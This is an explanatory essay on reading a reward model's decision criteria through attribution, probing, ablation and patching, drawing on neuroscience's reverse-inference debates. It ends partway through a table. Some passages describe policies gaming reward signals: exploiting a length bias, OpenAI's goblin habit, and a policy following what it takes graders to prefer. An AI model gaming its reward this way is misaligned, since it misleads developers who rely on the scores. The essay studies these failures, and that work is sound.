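# What attribution, probing, ablation and patching can show about a reward model's decision criteria

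## What is a reward model, and what would count as finding its decision criteria?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Its developers train it on human judgements, so that the responses people prefer tend to get higher rewards. They then use its scores in place of human judgements to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

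Ouyang and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The contractors worked from written instructions, but the reward model was trained only on the prompts, the responses and a record of which responses the contractors preferred. That record was noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

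Nobody writes down the rule a reward model uses to score responses. Any rule it follows is encoded in millions or billions of learned weights, and finding that rule means finding the model's criteria. An attribute is any property of a response, such as its length, its correctness or how much it flatters the user. An attribute is a criterion if changing it alone changes the reward. Researchers use attribution, probing, ablation and patching to look for criteria inside the network. All four methods have older counterparts in neuroscience, where researchers have argued for decades about what an active brain region or a lesion proves.

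### A language model with a different last layer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides such a model into two parts. The backbone turns a sequence of tokens into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The unembedding matrix turns that list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

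To make a reward model, developers take off the unembedding matrix and attach a linear layer with a single output. They run the prompt and response through the backbone together and apply the new layer to the hidden state at the last token, the only position whose state can draw on the whole text. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. The reward is then

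reward = w · h + b

where h is the final hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The weight list w is the reward direction. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, took apart, both lists have 4,096 entries and the backbone has 32 layers. Reward models in use range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

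Single-output reward models are the most common kind and the simplest to study, but there are other designs. ArmoRM, the second model that Nadaf studied, has 19 outputs and a gate that weights them according to the prompt. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning.

### Training on pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, of which a person judged one to be better. To learn from them, developers need a formula that turns two rewards into a probability of winning, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Nathan Lambert, derives it step by step. Give each item a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now set each strength to e raised to the power of the reward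 r. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, their strengths are about 7.39 and 1.65, and the probability that the first is preferred is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. The formula gives the same answer from the reward difference of 1.5 alone. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82, because a constant added to both scores cancels out.

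The loss for a pair, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the person chose:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is about 0.20 if the person chose the response with reward 2.0, and about 1.70 if they chose the other one. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the person's choice, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

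Nothing in this loss refers to correctness, length or any other attribute. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the winner. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if most of the winning responses are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may come to reward detail and politeness even on prompts where they are irrelevant. The standard example is length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that longer responses tend to score higher because they contain more information and so are more likely to include what the annotator wanted. A network that learned to reward length and one that learned to reward including the wanted information could fit the same pairs about equally well.

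### The residual stream and the reward direction

The backbone of a modern language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the other part, a small network called an MLP, processes the state at each token separately. Each part adds its result to the state instead of overwriting it, so the state at a token is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this view of the transformer.

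For a reward model the running sum has a convenient consequence. The final state is the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers added, and the reward is a dot product with that state. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the reward splits into one term per part:

reward = w · (initial encoding) + w · (attention 1) + w · (MLP 1) + … + b

Nadaf bases his whole toolkit on this equation. The equation is exact once the final normalisation step, which rescales the state just before the last layer, is folded into w.

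An example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows how this works. Let the reward direction be (1, −0.5) and the constant zero. The initial encoding is (0.2, 0.4), one layer adds (1, 0) and a later one adds (0.5, −0.6). The final state is (1.7, −0.2) and the reward is 1.8, of which the encoding contributes 0, the first layer 1.0 and the later layer 0.8. Suppose another component adds (1, 2). This changes the state considerably but directly contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the reward, because (1, 2) is at right angles to the reward direction. If the component comes early in the stack, though, a later layer may still transform what it added into something that affects the reward. The terms of the sum give each component's direct contribution, but they are labelled by layer rather than by attribute.

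### Four methods and their relatives in neuroscience

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can measure or alter, such as a neuron, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention part), a whole layer, or a feature that a second network has learned to identify.

Attribution divides a score among inputs or components without altering the network, as the sum of dot products above does. Attribution corresponds to recording in neuroscience, where an experimenter measures which cells or regions are active while a subject does a task.

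A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from the network's internal activity. For example, a probe could use the network's state after layer 12 to predict whether a response is correct. Neuroscientists use a similar method, called decoding, when they train a classifier to tell from brain activity which picture a person is looking at.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a fixed or average value, to see how the reward changes. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) identified the neurons that were most active on a given kind of data and set them to zero. The counterpart in neuroscience is the lesion study, in which researchers test what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to part of the brain.

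Patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and a preference pair supplies the two inputs. The most similar method in neuroscience is stimulation, where an experimenter drives cells with current or light. Patching differs in that the network itself, rather than the experimenter, produced the pattern being imposed.

Artificial networks are much easier to record and manipulate than brains. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah notes that he can record every neuron in a network without noise, on as many inputs as he likes, and return to the same unchanged neurons for more data. He can also silence a neuron or set it to any value, and other researchers can examine the same neuron. A neuroscientist can record only a sample of cells for a limited time, in a brain that differs from every other. *NeuroAI for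 AI Safety* (2024) adds that many neuroscience methods exist to get the most out of few, noisy samples, which isn't a problem with artificial networks.

A researcher can run a reward model twice on the same response, altering one component and keeping everything else identical. Any change in the reward then comes from the alteration. Establishing that for one response takes no statistics, whereas a lesion study has to allow for what the patient was like before the injury. But exact measurement doesn't settle what the component was doing. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers know every weight and operation of a network and still do not understand the system. Neuroscience's old disputes about inference therefore still apply to reward models, even though those about noise and small samples do not.

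### Five claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone reports that a reward model "uses length". That could mean any of the following.

- Length correlates with reward. Across some set of responses, the longer ones score higher.
- The model represents length. A probe can read it from the internal activity.
- Some component, supposedly the one that handles length, is necessary. The score changes when a researcher removes it.
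- That component's activity is sufficient. Copying it from a long response into the run on a short one shifts the score.
- Length is a criterion. Making a response longer, and changing nothing else about it, changes the reward.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Suppose a small reward model that cannot do arithmetic scores answers to maths problems, and the correct answers in the test set happen to be longer because they show their working. If the model rewards length, correctness will correlate with reward because of this pattern in the test set, even though nothing inside the network distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one of the same length.

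A larger model may well distinguish them. Its backbone learned to predict text before it became a reward model, and could easily have learned some arithmetic in the process. A probe would then find correctness in the middle layers. But the training pairs may never have made the reward depend on correctness. In that case, the components that represent correctness are not necessary, and a researcher could remove them without changing the score.

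Necessity can also hold without sufficiency. Imagine that one component signals that the final answer is right, another signals that the response addresses the question, and a later layer raises the reward only when both are active. Removing either component lowers the score of a good response. Copying the first component's activity into the run on a response that is wrong and also off the topic does nothing, since the other signal is missing. (The reverse happens too. If two components each carry enough of a signal to raise the reward, either will do, and neither is necessary.)

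The gap between sufficiency and a criterion is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a researcher copies one component's activity from a long response into the model's run on a short one, and the reward goes up. This shows that the component can change the score, but not which attribute of the response activates it. The component might respond to length, or to something else that differs between the two responses, such as worked steps or examples. In that second case, padding the short response with empty sentences may leave the reward unchanged.

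A decision criterion is an attribute of the text, but claims of necessity and sufficiency are about components of the model. An experiment on a component can therefore identify a criterion only once someone has also established what the component responds to.

The direct way to test a criterion is to edit a response and compare the rewards before and after. For example, changing one digit in the final answer changes whether it is correct but not how long it is. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, but there are two reasons to look anyway. First, it is hard to change one attribute without changing others. Padding a response makes it longer, but also more repetitive and less relevant. Second, an edit can only test an attribute that somebody has thought of, and inspecting the network may reveal others.

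### Why the difference matters for training

In human-labelled data, a correlate and a criterion occur together, so it makes little difference which one the reward model has learned. They stop occurring together when a policy is trained against the reward model, because the policy writes new responses and the training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 per word and nothing for correctness. In the labelled data, correct answers average 150 words and incorrect ones 100. A typical correct answer then scores 1.5 against 1.0, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 62% chance of winning, so the scores seem to track correctness weakly. But the policy can produce a wrong answer of 300 words, which scores 3.0 against 1.5 for the typical correct answer, and the predicted chance that people would prefer it is 82%. Developers usually add a penalty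 for drifting far from the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The penalty slows the policy's shift towards longer answers, but the reward model still scores only length.

OpenAI has described a real case in which its models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures at odd moments. The company traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal for good answers had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The mechanism is the same whether or not the signal came from a Bradley-Terry model. Probably nobody would have listed creature metaphors among the attributes to test beforehand. OpenAI's *Where the goblins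 came from* says the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins.

There is also some evidence that a policy can come to follow whatever it takes the grader's preferences to be. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes an experiment with two copies of one model. One copy was trained on invented documents in which graders reward a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as EU law, requires the opposite. The other copy was trained on documents with these roles reversed. The researchers measured how much more often the feature appeared in the first copy's output than in the second's. They repeated the experiment at several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of the o3 model, and the difference was larger at later checkpoints.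 The documents were fictional and the test covers one training run, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. If the tendency is general, though, an unintended criterion could influence a policy that has only learned about it and has never been rewarded for meeting it.

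## When does activity in a component show which process is at work?

If a component of a reward model is active on flattering responses, a researcher may well call it a flattery feature and conclude, the next time it is active, that the model is responding to flattery. Neuroscientists reason in the same way when they conclude that a mental process is under way because a brain region linked to it is active, which they call reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of reverse inference in the discussion sections of brain imaging papers.

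### From activity back to process

In a typical imaging experiment, researchers give people a task that should involve a particular process, such as reading, and measure which regions become more active than in a comparison task. Enough experiments of this kind support a claim of the form "when process X is under way, region Z is active". A reverse inference starts from activity in region Z during a new task and concludes that the task must involve process X. One of Poldrack's examples is a study in which the striatum, a deep brain region that earlier work had linked to reward, was more active when rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The experimenters concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

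In logic this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. "If X, then Z" and "Z" do not together give X, because something else may have produced Z. The argument would be valid only if Z were active in no other circumstances. But an invalid argument can still make its conclusion more probable, and Poldrack uses Bayes' theorem to work out by how much:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / P(Z)

Here P(X | Z) is the probability of the process given the activity. Writing the same formula for "not X" and dividing one by the other removes P(Z):

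P(X | Z) / P(not X | Z) = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × [P(X) / P(not X)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, the odds on the process before anyone looked at the scan. The left side is the posterior odds. The ratio connecting them, the Bayes factor, measures selectivity, which is how much more often the region is active when the process is present than when it is absent.

Poldrack illustrates this with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, every rainy day is cloudy, and 30% of all days are cloudy. Then 12.5% of dry days are cloudy, and the Bayes factor is 1 / 0.125 = 8. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become posterior odds of 2 to 1, so the chance of rain on a cloudy day is 67%, even though every rainy day is cloudy.

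### Language and Broca's area

To measure how selective a real brain region is, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity in a 20 mm wide cube around a point in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists associate with language.

| | Language study | Other study |
|---|---|---|
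| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.50 that a task involves language should raise it to 0.69 on seeing the region active. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

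The even prior was only for illustration. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and using that as the prior gives a posterior of 166 / 365, or 45%. Most of the comparisons that activated Broca's area therefore did not involve language, even though the area's link to language is among the most famous between a brain region and a function.

The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It rose to 4.5 with a 4 mm cube around the same point and fell to 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. A larger region includes more tissue that does other things, and the regions researchers usually name are large. The part of the frontal lobe they often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube.

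If a brain region is active in many kinds of task, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them, however reliably it responds. Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* quotes an example from Tal Yarkoni. Suppose a region is active in 80% of difficult memory tasks, but also in about 80% of tasks involving pain, emotion or recognition. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, so seeing the region active barely changes the probability that the task involves memory. Activity in a region that responds in only 8% of memory tasks and 1% of others would be far better evidence, with a Bayes factor of 8.

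According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, studies based on a large database have found the front part of the insula active in a wide range of tasks. Yet a piece of political commentary, quoted in Poldrack's slides for a talk, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, treated activity in the insula as evidence that voters felt disgust at the politician John Edwards.

### What defenders of the inference reply

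Poldrack wanted to keep reverse inference and suggested two ways to strengthen it. Researchers could use more selective regions or networks, or raise the prior with independent evidence, such as response times that fit the same explanation. He and others also began measuring selectivity on a larger scale. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016), Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that the problem is practical. No single experiment can include enough different tasks to show that a region is specific to one process, but thousands of experiments together might.

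The best-known tool for this is NeuroSynth, which Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). It scans published articles for frequently used terms, such as "pain", and for the coordinates of brain activity. It then estimates how probable each term is, given activity at a particular point in the brain. The database has grown to more than 14,000 studies.

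In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. They compared pain with three rival processes, then with more than 3,000 other terms, and the evidence favored pain. Other researchers had long taken activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts how that reading failed when effort without any conflict turned out to activate the region too.

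Yarkoni rejected the conclusion in *Still not selective* and in an earlier post. One of his objections was that the analysis compared z-scores, which measure how sure one can be that an association exists, when it needed to compare the strength of the associations. Another concerned base rates. The term "pain" appears in 3.5% of the studies and "memory" in 16%, but NeuroSynth gives every term a prior of 0.5 so that terms can be compared. With an invented Bayes factor of 5 for pain, a prior of 0.5 would give a posterior of 83%, and a prior of 3.5% would give 15%. Neither prior is really right, because how often neuroscientists study pain is a poor guide to how often people in scanners feel it. Yarkoni concluded that activity in this region reveals "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study.

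The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a method that doesn't need a prior, which Calzavarini and Cevolani describe as purely "likelihoodist". It compares two named processes by how probable the activity would be under each. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve fear and 20% of tasks that involve disgust. Activity then favours fear over disgust by 3 to 1, whatever else activates the region and however common either emotion is. This method is sound, and it supports many inferences in which an experimenter has already narrowed the possibilities to two. But its conclusion is weaker, because activity can favour fear over disgust even when the person feels neither.

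Calzavarini and Cevolani defend reverse inference differently, by separating two uses of it. The strong form treats the inference as a reason to accept a conclusion, as Lieberman and Eisenberger did, while the weak form uses it to find hypotheses worth testing. Their example is a study of the striatum in which NeuroSynth linked one part, the posterior caudate, to working memory and arithmetic. Researchers had usually credited these to the cortex, so the link was a new hypothesis to test. Weak reverse inference needs much less selectivity, because a wrong guess wastes only one experiment.

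### Inferring forwards

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006), a companion article to Poldrack's, describes an argument that doesn't need selective regions. One theory is that two experimental conditions involve different processes, and another is that they differ only in the amount of a single process. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, that favours the first theory, whichever regions are involved.

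Henson's example is recognition memory. People look at words they studied earlier and say whether they remember the moment of seeing each one or just know that it is familiar. Some psychologists think these are two kinds of memory, while others think "remember" is a stronger version of "know". In a study of 11 volunteers, Henson and colleagues found one region at the back of the brain more active for "remember" and one in the right frontal lobe more active for "know".

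A single process might produce that crossover by exciting one region and inhibiting the other, so Henson also requires activity in both regions to change in the same direction, relative to a baseline, in at least one of the conditions. With new words as the baseline, both regions met this requirement. He also has to assume that a process uses the same regions in every condition of an experiment.

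The conclusion still depended on which theories were being compared. In a second experiment, people rated their confidence, and the frontal region was most active when they were unsure, whether they judged the word old or new. A theory with a single kind of memory could explain this if it also included a process that checks doubtful answers.

To apply this argument to a reward model, suppose one theory is that the model marks down wrong answers and off-topic answers through a single estimate of quality, and another is that it uses two separate processes. Comparing activity on a set of wrong answers with activity on a set of off-topic ones would prove little, because the early layers encode the words themselves and their activity will differ between the sets under either theory. Henson avoided most of this problem by showing volunteers the same kind of words throughout and sorting the trials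 by the volunteers' answers. A researcher could come close to his design by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt, so that the same sentence is correct after one question, wrong after a second and off topic after a third. The researcher would still need to test separately the assumption that a single process uses the same components in every condition.

### A feature labelled "flattery"

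Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the internal activity of the network under study as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands. The features are unnamed, so a person or a language model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a label for it. People may then use the label for reverse inference, taking the feature's activity as evidence that the process named by the label is at work.

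Suppose a feature labeled "flattery" is active on 60% of flattering responses and 20% of all others, and 5% of responses are flattering. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are flattering, and the feature is active on 30 of them. It is also active on 190 of the other 950. So about 14% of the responses that activate the feature are flattering (30 out of 220). In terms of odds, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by a Bayes factor of 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 19.

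Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of flattering and ordinary responses. On such a set, the same feature would give a much higher posterior, 75%, only because flattery is more common there. At the real base rate, an active feature would need a Bayes factor of 19 to make flattery as likely as not.

It also matters what the other 190 responses are. Suppose 200 of the 950 contain deserved praise, and the feature is active on 110 of those. In Machery's comparison, the feature is then active on 60% of flattering responses and 55% of responses with deserved praise, so it barely separates the two. "Praise" would be a better label, because the feature is active on 140 of the 250 responses that contain flattery or deserved praise, against 80 of the remaining 750. With that label, the Bayes factor rises to 5.25 and the posterior to 64%. A component can look unselective because nobody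 has tested it against the right category. Poldrack saw the same difficulty in BrainMap, whose categories were much coarser than psychologists' theories.

Poldrack could estimate selectivity only from experiments that other people had chosen to run and publish. This limit does not apply to a reward model. Mental processes are also hidden, whereas flattery is visible in the text. But a feature that was active on every flattering response and no others might still have no effect on the reward, so even perfect selectivity would not show that flattery is a criterion.

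### Safety features in SAFER

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features of this kind in reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets. The models had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder, reading the residual stream about three quarters of the way up, supplied 16,384 features. For each feature the researchers added up its activity at the ends of sentences, separately for all the chosen responses and all the rejected ones, and computed a contrast:

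s = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

The constant C, an average over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o read passages that activated the highest-ranked features and rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept 32 features with the top rating.

The contrast between chosen and rejected responses resembles the subtraction of one task from another in brain imaging, and has similar weaknesses. The responses differ in everything that people cared about, not only safety, and may also differ in length. Poldrack and Yarkoni warn that the fMRI signal adds up over time, so a region that merely works for longer looks more active. Shi and colleagues' sums similarly grow with the number of sentences.

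GPT-4o's ratings should remove many irrelevant features, and there is some evidence that they are meaningful. On 500 randomly sampled features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same score more than 80% of the time, and features with a high contrast got higher ratings than features picked at random. But the instructions assigned a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals. The top-ranked feature had a contrast of 0.59, meaning its total activity was at least 3.8 times higher in chosen responses. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Perhaps the chosen responses mention the harm in order to refuse it. Either way, the label "safety-related" covers both unsafe content and refusals, so it doesn't show whether the feature would raise or lower the reward.

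Next, the researchers scored every preference pair in the training data by how strongly the 32 features favoured the chosen response. They flipped the human label on the top 5% and fine-tuned a new reward model on the edited data, starting again from the same language model. For comparison, they flipped the same number of pairs picked in other ways. The figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first.

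| How the researchers picked the pairs to flip | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By ratings from GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping the pairs that the features picked out lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2. So the features track something specific to safety, and they do so better than GPT-4o-mini did when it rated the pairs directly.

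This is good evidence about the data but only indirect evidence about the original reward model, because the experiment changed the training pairs and measured new models trained on them. A classifier that recognised refusals of harmful requests, and was not part of any reward model, could have picked out much the same pairs, and flipping them would have done similar damage.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer. While the reward model was scoring, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one feature by five. GPT-4o had linked this feature to refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. The rise on safety pairs shows that the feature can raise the reward. The small rise on chat pairs mostly reflects how selectively the feature activates, because it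 is rarely active on ordinary chat and multiplying zero activity has no effect. The researchers report the rejected response's score for only one pair, where it did not change, so there is little evidence of how the feature affects the reward difference in general.

### ArmoRM's labelled outputs

The developers of ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, labelled each output before there was any activity to interpret, and trained it to predict ratings on a particular scale. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* explains that objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety should let people check that the model's decisions agree with human preferences.

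An independent researcher tested the 19 outputs one at a time, counting how often each gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. An output passed if it was right on at least 65% of pairs, by a statistically significant margin. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, only the readability output passed, though a few others did better than chance. The safety output was right 52% of the time and the helpfulness output 43%. On RewardBench, 17 outputs passed. Every output except readability passed on pairs from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated responses on five separate scales.

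An output can measure its labelled attribute well and still fail to predict people's choices, so the hh-rlhf result does not prove that 18 labels are wrong. A perfect measure of verbosity, for example, would predict choices only if people liked verbose responses, and the verbosity output may have scored 39% on hh-rlhf just because they preferred shorter ones. A fairer test needs pairs that differ mainly in the labelled attribute. The researcher built these from HelpSteer2, choosing pairs that were at least two points apart on one scale and no more than one point apart on the rest. The verbosity output was right on 95% of such pairs, and the complexity output on 86%, though the complexity test had only 35 pairs.

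Some of the other labels in the audit, including engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, are doubtful because they aren't in the list of outputs that ArmoRM's developers published. That list names each output after a dataset and a scale, such as "code-readability". The results for the five HelpSteer scales are more reliable because their names do match the list. These outputs were also trained on an earlier dataset with the same five scales, so HelpSteer2 is close to their training data.

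A label on one of these outputs therefore accurately records which ratings the output learned to predict. On suitable pairs, the label can also accurately describe what the output responds to, but the output may also respond to other things. On 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness output was right 67% of the time, while the outputs that the audit calls safety, harmlessness and instruction-following were each right 71% of the time. The gap is eight pairs, too few to rank the outputs. A high score from any of those three outputs, whatever their right names are, was about as good a sign of helpfulness as a high score from the helpfulness output.

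## What does an attribution score say about a reward?

A component can be active without affecting the reward. Attribution measures the effect of each input or component by assigning it a share of the reward. Different attribution methods can assign different shares, even for very small functions, because they measure different things.

### Dividing a score among inputs

Suppose a reward depends on two inputs and cannot rise above 1:

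r = min(1, a + b)

Let a be 1 if the correct answer appears in the first line of a response, and b be 1 if it appears in the last line. If both are 1, the reward is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a similar small network to show how two common attribution methods fail.

Suppose the reward is min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. One attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes when an input changes slightly. The sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either input leaves the reward unchanged and both gradients are 0. Another method removes one input and measures the change in reward. This also gives 0 for each input, since min(1, 0 + 1) is still 1. But removing both inputs lowers the reward to 0, so they clearly matter.

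Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline, often all zeros. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i along the line

In the example, the line runs through the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The sum a + b is 2t, so the gradient for a is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, and its average is 0.5. The change in a is 1, so its attribution is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and b's is the same. The two attributions add up to 1, the reward at the input minus the reward at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general.

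Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a cost among people who share a service. To apply them to a reward, we add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when it is added. For example, if the reward is 1 when either a or b is present and 0 otherwise, adding a first raises the reward from 0 to 1, and b then adds nothing. The reverse happens when b is added first, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

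| Method | a | b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast would the reward change if this input changed slightly? |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | How far would the reward fall without this input alone? |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | What is this input's share of the rise if all inputs grow together? |
| Shapley values from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this input add, on average, if inputs arrive in random order? |

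A writer who wants to know whether deleting the closing line would lower the score needs the second row, and would be misled by the 0.5. But the zeros are misleading for someone asking whether the correct answer contributed to the score.

The last two rows agree only because the example is symmetric. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, a is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change. Shapley values split the change equally, because whichever input is changed second raises the minimum from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

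The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for min(1, a + b) is a response that already has the answer in its opening line, its reward is already 1. There is then no difference in reward to divide between the inputs, and integrated gradients gives 0 for both. A real reward model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the usual baseline for text is a list of zeros. The points between a token and this baseline do not correspond to tokens, so part of the result depends on how the network handles inputs that never appeared in training.

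### Credit for an attribute the model ignores

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for assigning a reward when some inputs are missing. One rule replaces the missing inputs with baseline values. Another averages the reward over all examples in a dataset that have the same values for the remaining inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the averaging rule can give credit to an input that the model does not use.

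Suppose again that a reward model gives 0.01 per word and nothing for correctness. Half of the responses in a dataset are correct, and every correct response has 150 words and every incorrect one has 100. The average reward is 1.25 and a correct response gets 1.5, which leaves 0.25 to divide between correctness and length. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.25, because the correct responses, which are also the 150-word ones, already average 1.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.125, although making the answer wrong at the same length would not change the reward. If missing features are instead filled in from an incorrect response of 100 words, length gets 0.5 and correctness gets nothing.

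Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model didn't use seven of its ten inputs, but the averaging rule still gave all seven a non-zero score. A score from this rule measures a correlation across the data, so it can't show that an attribute is one of the model's criteria.

### Dividing a score among components

Direct attribution instead relies on the network's structure, in which the reward is a sum of one dot product per component, plus terms for the initial encoding and the constant b. If cᵢ is the output of component i, its direct contribution is w · cᵢ. This decomposition is exact and requires no baseline. But it is exact for any weights, including those of an untrained network, so its exactness is not evidence that the parts are meaningful.

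Nadaf computed these terms for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The top ten components were also nearly the same for different kinds of pair, with overlaps between 0.82 and 1.00, where 1 means identical. One can therefore learn very little from a list of the largest contributors about which criterion the model is using. In ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs, the overlaps were lower, from 0.43 to 0.67.

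He also added up the terms from the first layer upwards. In the Skywork model, the running total of the reward difference reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the layers. The model may compute its judgement late, or it may compute it early and store it at right angles to the reward direction, where it adds nothing to the total until the last layers convert it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that projecting a component onto the output measures its direct effect but misses any effect that passes through later layers.

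### Only the difference counts

Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards, because adding a constant to the rewards of both responses in a pair doesn't change the loss. The constant can be different for every prompt, so two reward models could differ by 10 on every response to one prompt and by −3 on every response to another, and still have the same training loss.

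Such a constant also makes no difference to the policy that best balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. That policy gives a response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the top and Z by e^(c/β), which cancels. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this kind of cancellation to reconstruct a reward from the behaviour of a trained policy.

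Attribution on a single response ignores all this. Suppose a reward model has three components, with these direct contributions to two responses:

| What the component responds to | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
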